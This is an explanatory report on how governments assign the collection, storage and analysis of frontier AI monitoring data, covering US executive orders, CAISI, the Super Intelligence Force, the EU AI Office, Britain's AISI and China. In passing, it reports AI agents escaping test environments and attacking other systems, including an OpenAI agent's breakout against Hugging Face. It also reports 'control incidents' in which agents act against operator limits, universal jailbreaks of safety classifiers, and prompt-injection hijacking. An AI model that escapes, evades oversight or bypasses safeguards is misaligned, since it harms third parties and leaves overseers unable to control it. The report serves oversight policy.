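# Should one government body hold the data used to monitor frontier AI?

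## What would a government collect, and what does it mean to put one body in charge?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. The companies that train these models, known as developers, hold most of the detailed information about them, including how much computing power a model took to train, what it can do before the public has used it, and what went wrong along the way. Governments need part of that information to regulate frontier AI, or even just to have some warning of trouble. Monitoring data is whatever a government collects for this purpose. Lawmakers who require it must also decide which officials receive it, and they can make one organisation responsible or divide the job among several.

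Governments know less than developers mainly because the work happens inside companies. Once a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company gets none of this scrutiny, so officials hear of it only when the company chooses to tell them. Under a US bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, officials could request a developer's code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but they would already have to know which company to investigate. Nuclear regulators, by comparison, keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

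A case from autumn 2026 suggests how large the gap is. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to study its internal data for about eleven weeks. METR identified three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended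 the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Any official who asks for the same evidence will face the same two objections.

### The 2021 proposal

The idea of a standing government system for monitoring AI goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic. They complained that governments learned about AI by convening experts, which was too slow and haphazard. They proposed that officials regularly measure things that matter to policy, such as how well facial recognition works on different groups of people, so that changes become visible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology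 (NIST) had already tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems in 2019 and found large demographic disparities, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results. They also wanted officials to track research publications, benchmark scores and the use of large amounts of computing power, which might show early on who was likely to build highly capable systems.

Their plan was more modest than what governments discuss now. They expected officials to analyse what any customer could buy, and said the plan did not involve privileged access to companies' internal information. But they accepted that some security monitoring would depend on classified data or confidential exchanges with industry.

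Whittlestone and Clark argued that government should do the monitoring, because its teams would produce findings suited to actual decisions and the state would gain skilled people and reusable tools. Universities and contractors could help, provided that government set the objectives and kept the core datasets. The smallest version of the scheme was extra money for teams in existing agencies. A more ambitious government could set up a new team or department, or a network of experts from several agencies and universities with a central team to coordinate it and combine the results. Whittlestone and Clark did not choose among these options because the answer would depend on a country's existing institutions.

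Whittlestone and Clark worried that a "measurement body" with poor connections to the rest of government could produce information that no decision required. They recommended small pilot projects, each with a named official who needed the result. A new central department looks more exposed to this problem than a team inside the agency that wants the information, although Whittlestone and Clark did not make that comparison.

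### Six kinds of monitoring data

Later writers dropped the restriction to public information. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sorted the demands on developers into four groups: notice of frontier training runs, details of security, reports of large data centres and foreign cloud computing jobs, and the results of safety tests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) added incidents, near misses and usage statistics. By 2026 attention had moved to the AI that developers use in their own research. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for, at a minimum, mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

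| Monitoring data | Who holds it | How sensitive it is | Officials likely to want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of large training runs and computing sites | Developers; cloud and data centre companies | High before release: exposes plans and the location of hardware | Regulators, export control and national security staff |
| Test results and access to unreleased models | Developers; some outside evaluators | Very high where results concern weapons or hacking | Government model testers, biosecurity and cyber specialists |
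| Incident and near-miss reports | Developers; victims and users for harm outside the company | Varies: reputation and liability, plus any flaw still open to attack | Regulators, cyber defence agencies |
| Security arrangements | Developers and their cloud hosts | Very high: useful to a thief | Cyber defence and counter-intelligence staff |
| Aggregate usage figures | Developers and companies that resell access | Moderate, mostly commercial | Economic and labour ministries, misuse analysts |
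| AI used inside the companies | Developers, almost alone | Very high: research methods and strategy | Officials who track the pace of AI and the risk of losing control of it |

Notices of training runs are the easiest item to define. A developer can estimate the number of arithmetic operations before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that the companies supplying the computing power can verify the figure without disclosing proprietary details, which gives a government a second source. In one check Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A late reply indicates that a chip may be busy, but doesn't reveal what it is computing.

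The weak point is the reporting threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Belfield treated that number as the emerging standard. In December 2026 McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Belfield had conceded that the scheme would lose much of its point if algorithms improved significantly, as they have. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. A lower threshold will help for a while, but officials who see only the size of a training run will still misjudge the resulting model, so they need to read the notices alongside test results.

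Those results range from a single score to what testers find through hands-on access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The testers found ways round them, including "universal jailbreaks" that defeat safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text, is a single score that researchers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after that first stage of training. Developers rarely share it, but Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

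An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its limits, and a near miss is an event in which one almost did. Public collections capture incidents far better than near misses. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses and vulnerabilities. The developer may be the only one who knows about a near miss, and reporting it risks bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit.

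On security, officials would want to know how a developer protects its model weights from theft, how it screens staff and who can access its systems. Using a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, Belfield judged in 2024 that no developer had reached the third level, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. The top level requires protection against a hostile state, and Belfield expects developers to need help from intelligence and security agencies to reach it. Those agencies would learn about the defences while advising on them, even if developers sent their formal reports to another body.

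Aggregate usage figures show which tasks people give to AI and how fast each use is growing. Economic ministries could use them to track automation. The figures are less sensitive than the other data as long as they stay aggregate, because records of individual conversations contain personal information.

Information about how companies use AI internally is the newest category and the hardest to specify. Charnock and colleagues would ask how long models run without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much of a company's internal computing goes to internal models. Kwon and Casper count a system as internal when only the company can use it. Charnock and colleagues also include a publicly sold model if its developer uses it for sensitive work, such as training its successor. A reporting law with the narrower definition would not cover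 that use.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives examples of what such reports might contain. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and took some part in over 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by AI agents, and in one week of July safety work used 6% of the computing power for AI research and development. Anthropic chose the measures and the week, but a government collecting the same data could specify both and ask every developer for figures on the same basis.

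### Four steps and three arrangements

A body can be "in charge" of any or all of four steps: collecting the data, storing it, analysing it and acting on it. Each step can go to one body or several, and deciding who does one does not settle who does the others. Suppose a developer's tests show that an unreleased model gives expert help with making a pathogen. A central office might receive the report and keep it in a secure database, specialists at a biosecurity agency might assess it, and a regulator might then ask the developer to delay release. Alternatively, the biosecurity agency could do everything itself.

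In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose centralising the first two steps in a confidential national database of frontier models, housed in a government agency. Developers would enter each model's size, computing power, training data, security standards and test results, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Members of the public could check only whether a model was registered. They want the government to outsource little of the work, and cite as warnings the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft. The registry would have gaps. Incident reports might go to a separate database, and developers would have to register a model only before deploying it publicly, so a model kept for their own research would not have to appear.

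Kolt and colleagues, a group drawn partly from the developer Google DeepMind, propose dividing the data by who receives it. Details of training and usage would go to government alone. Reports on risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute their own reports. They admit that this division is hard to maintain, because a technique for making a model safe may also reveal how the developer makes it capable. Within government, they think different bodies may suit different data better than a single recipient would, with cyber and biosecurity agencies the obvious candidates in their fields. A developer might disclose a dangerous capability to some agencies and withhold it from others. Any recipient would need to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially.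 Gillian Hadfield co-authored both this proposal and the one for a registry, and the two can coexist, since one agency can run the registry while specialists receive the more dangerous test results directly.

Once the work includes analysis, people start to call it an "intelligence function", meaning that it turns information into warnings and advice. The term doesn't imply spying or an intelligence service. A public health institute performs this function when it tracks infections and warns ministers of an outbreak. A civilian body could do the same with AI near misses and test results, and the early warning systems that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind were largely of this kind.

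Acting on the data takes different skills from collecting it, and an agency with an excellent database may have no staff to respond to an incident. The slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop that May, distinguish reporting an incident from responding to it. A formal report goes one way, from company to authority, while in a response several parties contain the damage in real time. The slides warn against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond.

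Most ways to assign the steps fit one of three arrangements. Under a single body, one government organisation is legally responsible for collecting monitoring data and deciding who may use it. It could leave some of the analysis to others, but biosecurity specialists, for example, would need its permission to see the pathogen results. A lead agency coordinates other agencies that keep their own powers and data. It might design a common reporting form and write the joint assessment, while the biosecurity agency would hold its own copy of the pathogen results and could act on them without asking permission. With several independent recipients, the developer reports separately to every agency that has a legal claim to the data, and no agency has a duty to combine the information.

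The network Whittlestone and Clark described is closest to a lead agency, provided its members keep their own powers. The registry could serve any of the three arrangements. McKernon and colleagues would give only approved officials access to it, so whoever controls approval decides how far the registry is shared rather than held by one body.

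## Who receives the data in the US federal government?

The Commerce Department was at first close to being the only recipient. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report to the department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then the government has relied mainly on data that developers volunteer, and the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the director of national intelligence have each taken on part of the work.

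### Mandatory reports to Commerce

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, how it protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The reporting duty was in force by the end of January 2024, according to Mobile World Live's *US sets AI safety test rules*.

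Commerce also drafted a rule that would have required American cloud companies to tell the government when overseas developers trained the most powerful models on their servers. Biden based this part of the order on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks, as he explained in a letter that the House printed as *House Document 118-75*.

The developers' reports went to Commerce, but other departments did some of the analysis. Nine agencies sent their assessments of AI's risks to the Department of Homeland Security. The order also required Homeland Security to study, in consultation with the Energy Department, whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to a chart of the order's tasks by the law firm Brownstein.

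In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed making those reports quarterly. Companies would have notified the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large computing cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which they would have had thirty days to answer. Two Commerce offices would have held different parts of the data, the bureau from these notices and the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) from testing models.

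The bureau had not finished the rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He rescinded Biden's order that day through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### CAISI's voluntary agreements

The government still had its voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after public release. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 made the institute the official contact for AI companies and directed it to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, according to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead*. The memorandum also directed the Energy Department to develop quick tests for nuclear and radiological threats.

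Trump's officials renamed the institute CAISI but kept it as the contact for industry. In May 2026, NIST, which houses CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. CAISI had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

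These agreements give CAISI access to models, which is only part of what Biden's order covered. They do not require the companies to report every large training run, and test results can stay private. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out other frontier developers.

CAISI has very little money for this work. Its 2026 budget is about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million is one year's share of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House Science Committee in June, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise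 $100 million.

CAISI's lack of a statutory mandate may matter more than its budget. It manages the testing agreements, evaluates foreign models and in theory coordinates other agencies on AI risks, but no law assigns it any of these duties. Neither the federal government nor the developers are legally required to act on its findings. No law protects its leadership either, and in April the White House removed its new head after four days. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's current role into law and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST.

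### The dispute of spring 2026

Much more senior officials became concerned with testing in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, reports in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. Treasury had done very little on AI policy until then.

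The Commerce Department announced CAISI's new agreements on 5 May. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was meanwhile drafting a framework that would require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also proposed an evaluation centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. By 8 May CAISI had taken the announcement offline. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter, who said CAISI had been told to remove it while the White House worked out a new executive order.

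*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) described a fight between Commerce officials and national security aides over who would control AI policy. Its sources were anonymous, but the withdrawn announcement and the terms of the June order fit its account.

The case for the intelligence agencies is that they know a great deal about cyberattacks and about what AI could do for an adversary. This expertise is relevant because the model that had alarmed the White House was dangerous mainly for its ability to hack. Horizon describes the NSA's technical cyber staff as among the strongest in government. Realistic hacking tests may also use secret methods of attack, which would favour an agency that already works with classified material.

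Commerce's side could reply that CAISI had a two-year head start. It had tests, agreements with the companies and some of Washington's best technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. OpenAI and others in the industry argued publicly that a civilian agency should run evaluations. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, adds that AI affects the whole economy and that companies also worry about biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality. He would let the intelligence agencies help assess models but not control the process.

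Uren thinks no single agency has all the expertise, which also counts against giving everything to CAISI. The Energy Department's three nuclear weapons laboratories have classified facilities and specialists in weapons of mass destruction. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named Energy, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as possible homes for that kind of testing. The case for the NSA is therefore strong for hacking but gets weaker as officials' concerns extend to other threats. Similarly, Horizon suggests that an alarming advance in AI for biology would probably lead different offices to take the lead.

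### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In May he had nearly signed a version with a ninety-day review of new models, but withdrew it over worries that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China, according to CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), cuts the review to thirty days.

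Section 2 is mostly about defending computer networks, but clause 2(d) sets up a new place for companies to send information. It gave the Treasury thirty days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws, check those found and help distribute patches. It deals with weaknesses that AI finds in other people's software, whereas CAISI studies the models.

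Section 3, which covers access to the models, makes three officials jointly responsible: the treasury secretary; the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), acting through the NSA's director; and the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA's director. They had sixty days to finish and had to consult the White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the president's science adviser; and the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. The order does not name CAISI.

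Under clause 3(a), the three officials develop and maintain a classified process for testing how well models can carry out or support cyber operations. The process also needs a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. Commerce and NIST are not on this list, so although NIST can advise on how the tests work, it has no guaranteed say in the NSA director's decision.

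The wording leaves some doubt about how much the NSA's director decides. Read literally, the clause lets the director choose the threshold, while Horizon interprets it as also letting the director designate each model. The process measures cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would presumably not qualify.

Clause 3(b) directs the same officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development is covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer could also work with officials to choose those partners. The clause names "the Federal Government" as the recipient but doesn't specify which agency has access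 or keeps the results.

Under the framework, access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirements on use could include a use restriction, a rule that data given for one purpose may not be used for another, but the order does not set one. Section 5(c) says the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need to rely on a separate agreement or some other law.

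Under clause 3(c), the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models, so the government can invite developers to take part but cannot use the section to compel them. The Congressional Research Service warns that the reviews could miss important models if major developers decline or if officials define covered models narrowly. It treats the NSA as the lead on the classified tests and the Treasury as the lead on the framework, although the text makes the NSA, the Treasury and CISA jointly responsible for both.

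Treasury, CISA and the NSA all have other problems to solve. The order provides no new money, and Treasury had not specifically asked for any to run the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year. By June CISA was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon. The NSA has the technical staff, but a companion memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June (National Security Presidential Memorandum 11) gave it more work. The agency's AI Security Center is to form partnerships with willing companies to test systems jointly, help vet employees and strengthen data centres. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the partnership programme, which would also share intelligence about threats, was due by October. Through this work, the NSA is likely to learn about developers' security arrangements.

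### What happened to the plan in practice

Within two weeks of the order, a confrontation with Anthropic showed that the formal assignments settled little. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on the company, which responded by taking down Mythos and another model, Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer reports that the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, and attributes the outcome to a contest among people close to the president. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed Commerce to help restore access.

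Information also reached the government through personal contacts. Amazon's point of contact for its concerns about safety at Anthropic was Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Cairncross thought that Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought that Cairncross had lacked urgency. A company with a warning could reasonably have contacted any of several offices, and the order did not specify which.

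The officials finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. On 4 August they briefed a few technology companies and said they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies outside the meeting may not volunteer for a review whose terms they have not seen, a concern some in the industry raised.

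The known details come from people who heard about the briefing. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. This scope may be wider than that of the cyber tests in the order, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither condition was clearly defined. Companies are to submit models nearly ready for launch, so officials may see little of the earlier versions that developers use internally. Various administration officials run the review, with no single agency in charge.

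CAISI may have recovered some of its position. Transformer reported in July that CAISI would have a "crucial" part in the new process, and Horizon says the NSA's centre works with it on evaluations. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the review CAISI does. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even confirm that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive.

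### The Super Intelligence Force

A series of escapes by AI agents during the summer moved attention from testing to incidents. An OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other developers then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them. Testing before release does little to shorten these delays, since an agent can escape while the developer is still training or evaluating it.

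On 29 September the largest developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* explains that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that will coordinate AI strategy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. This gives the director a much wider role than Cairncross had proposed five months earlier, when he suggested putting an evaluation centre in the director's office.

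One official heads the Force, but under its first plans several government bodies would receive data. The Force divided its work among three committees when it first met on 15 October. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took reporting and response. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, took critical infrastructure, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took law enforcement. Information about AI's effects on workers and the economy will go to the Labor Department, and the FTC or the Justice Department will pursue any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

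Michael has the task most relevant to monitoring data, which is to design the protocols through which developers give the government early warnings and regular notifications of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The White House's account of the meeting does not name the agency that would receive these reports. On 12 November, Michael reported progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. The Force also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

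It is still unclear whether the reports will be compulsory. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Two days later, Clayton said on television that the public wanted government to be "the cop on the beat" and cited incomplete visa applications from Anthropic's agents as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. The Force can recommend mandatory reporting, but that would need a legal basis, which the accord does not provide.

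The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, but sources differ on when that period began. MeriTalk counts from Trump's announcement on 4 October, which would put the deadline on 1 February 2027. According to the White House readout reported by CNA, the first meeting formally established the group, and counting from 15 October would put the deadline on 12 February. Wiles may extend the mandate or pass the work to another body, according to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*. The Force is temporary, so a permanent agency will have to store and analyse the reports if they are to remain useful after it closes.

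The most recent step relies on the companies' own governance. On 3 December, officials from the Force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December, each company is to have its own staff and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

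The auditors could produce much of the evidence that officials lack, but it may stay inside the companies. In October Kupor suggested that auditors might report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The government would then hold less of the sensitive material, but it would depend on boards to notice which findings mattered unless officials could read the underlying reports whenever they chose.

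### Where incident reports go now

While Michael works on a permanent process, developers have interim guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. It sets out voluntary practices for incidents that occur while a company trains or evaluates AI agents. The guidance mainly covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's limits. A control near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

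The recipient depends on the kind of report. According to a summary in the National Law Review, companies should meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA and law enforcement, then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to both CAISI and the NSA's centre for AI security. The voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Developers should also notify the organisations whose systems the agent compromised. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that, where appropriate, they should tell the public as early as feasible.

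The distinction makes sense because a cyber incident report describes an attack on a computer system, while a control incident report describes an AI system that misbehaved. But one event can be both a cyber incident and a control incident. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, CISA may need to know about the break-in, while CAISI and the NSA want to know why the agent did it. A developer that follows the guidance would report to all three agencies, and someone would have to combine the two accounts.

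The guidance treats an agent's actions as instructed if they result from a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the agent reads. A hijacked agent could therefore do the same damage as a disobedient one without causing a "control incident". The new voluntary channel to CAISI would not cover such a case unless the agent had also departed from its instructions, though the developer might still have to report the damage to CISA.

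The arrangement is closest to several recipients with a temporary coordinator. Clayton can convene the agencies, and three of them agreed on a common request in the joint guidance. But the coordination depends on presidential directions and agreements that a president can change, and no statute makes one agency responsible for combining the data. Notices of large training runs and information about how developers use AI in their own research have no clear federal recipient.

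| Monitoring data | Federal recipient as of December 2026 | Basis | Must developers provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of large training runs and computing clusters | None named; Commerce until January 2025 | Executive Order 14110, now revoked | No longer |
| Access to unreleased models | CAISI; officials from several agencies under the August framework | Testing agreements; Executive Order 14409 | No |
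| Results of classified cyber tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA maintain the tests; no single holder named | Executive Order 14409 | No |
| Software flaws that AI helps to find | Treasury's clearinghouse | Executive Order 14409 | No |
| Developers' security arrangements | NSA, through partnerships with willing companies | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | No |
| Cyber incidents | CISA and law enforcement | Existing reporting laws | Where those laws apply |
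| Control incidents and near misses | CAISI and NSA | Joint guidance of 16 October | No, though the Force is considering a duty |
| Effects on workers and the economy | Labor Department | Plans of the Super Intelligence Force | Not settled |
| Findings of outside auditors | None named; company boards under Kupor's suggestion | White House Accord | No |
| AI used in developers' own research | None named | None | No |

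## How have other governments and the US states assigned the task?

The European Union and three US states have passed laws naming the office that receives developers' reports, but the US federal government has not. Britain, like the US federal government, relies on voluntary testing, but its institute is much larger than CAISI. China requires companies to register generative AI services with its internet regulator.

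### The European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, from those that sell AI systems for particular uses. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", have extra duties. These duties are in effect the EU's rules for frontier AI.

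The duties date from August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can begin by requesting documents and information, and a developer risks a fine for incomplete or misleading answers. The office can also evaluate a model and request access to it. It can then require a developer to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, ask the developer to withdraw the model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

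Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Under a code of practice that OpenAI has signed, a developer has five days to report a cybersecurity breach, and fifteen if an incident seriously harms people's health or rights, damages property or harms the environment (TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

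National authorities supervise most "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), a market surveillance authority in each country checks systems after they go on sale and can request documents and impose fines, though a separate authority may do this for banks or the police. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that incidents involving these systems come under a different article of the Act, with its own guidance. If a hospital's triage system, built on a frontier model, contributed to a patient's death, the system's maker would report to a national authority, the model's developer might have to report to the AI Office, and someone would need to connect the two reports. Most of the high-risk rules will not apply until 2027 or 2028, so the EU has little experience of this arrangement yet.

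The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves some of the national authorities' work to the AI Office. When the same company makes a model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises both. It also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this division for the rules on transparency and banned practices. Under these rules, national authorities supervise other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises those that EU institutions use. A frontier developer therefore increasingly deals with one supervisor, although the EU still has many.

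The AI Office has sources besides developers' own accounts. Developers' employees can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build on developers' models can file complaints through a separate channel. A panel of sixty independent experts advises both the Office and the national authorities. The Act also allows some information sharing outside the EU. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Commission and member states can make confidentiality agreements with other countries, so US officials might get information from the EU that US law does not require developers to give them.

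The Office has a small staff for these powers. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Office had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

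### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos, although it has no regulatory powers. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which would be nearly $90 million a year, and more than three times its staff. The safety documentation published by Anthropic for Mythos and Fable, and by OpenAI for GPT-5.6, lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISI. This comparison may slightly understate CAISI's work, because in June the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and some of its findings may also have stayed private.

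AISI's influence within government comes partly from its staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 it took on an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and its findings inform regulators. These links let a civilian institute draw on the intelligence services' expertise without giving them control of testing. But the links depend on appointments and working relationships that a later government could change.

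The government learns more from AISI's work about what models can do than about what has gone wrong with them. In 2024 Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described the lack of incident reporting as a gap in the UK's regulation of AI. Shaffer Shane observed in *AI incident reporting* that authorities in aviation and medicine already collect and investigate incidents. A developer that works closely with AISI may well tell it about an escape, but AISI has no regulatory power to require this.

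### China

China's rules mainly cover AI services that companies offer the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services in 2023 jointly with six other bodies, including the ministries for industry, science and public security. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. The other bodies supervise AI within their own fields, so oversight is divided among several agencies even though registration is centralized.

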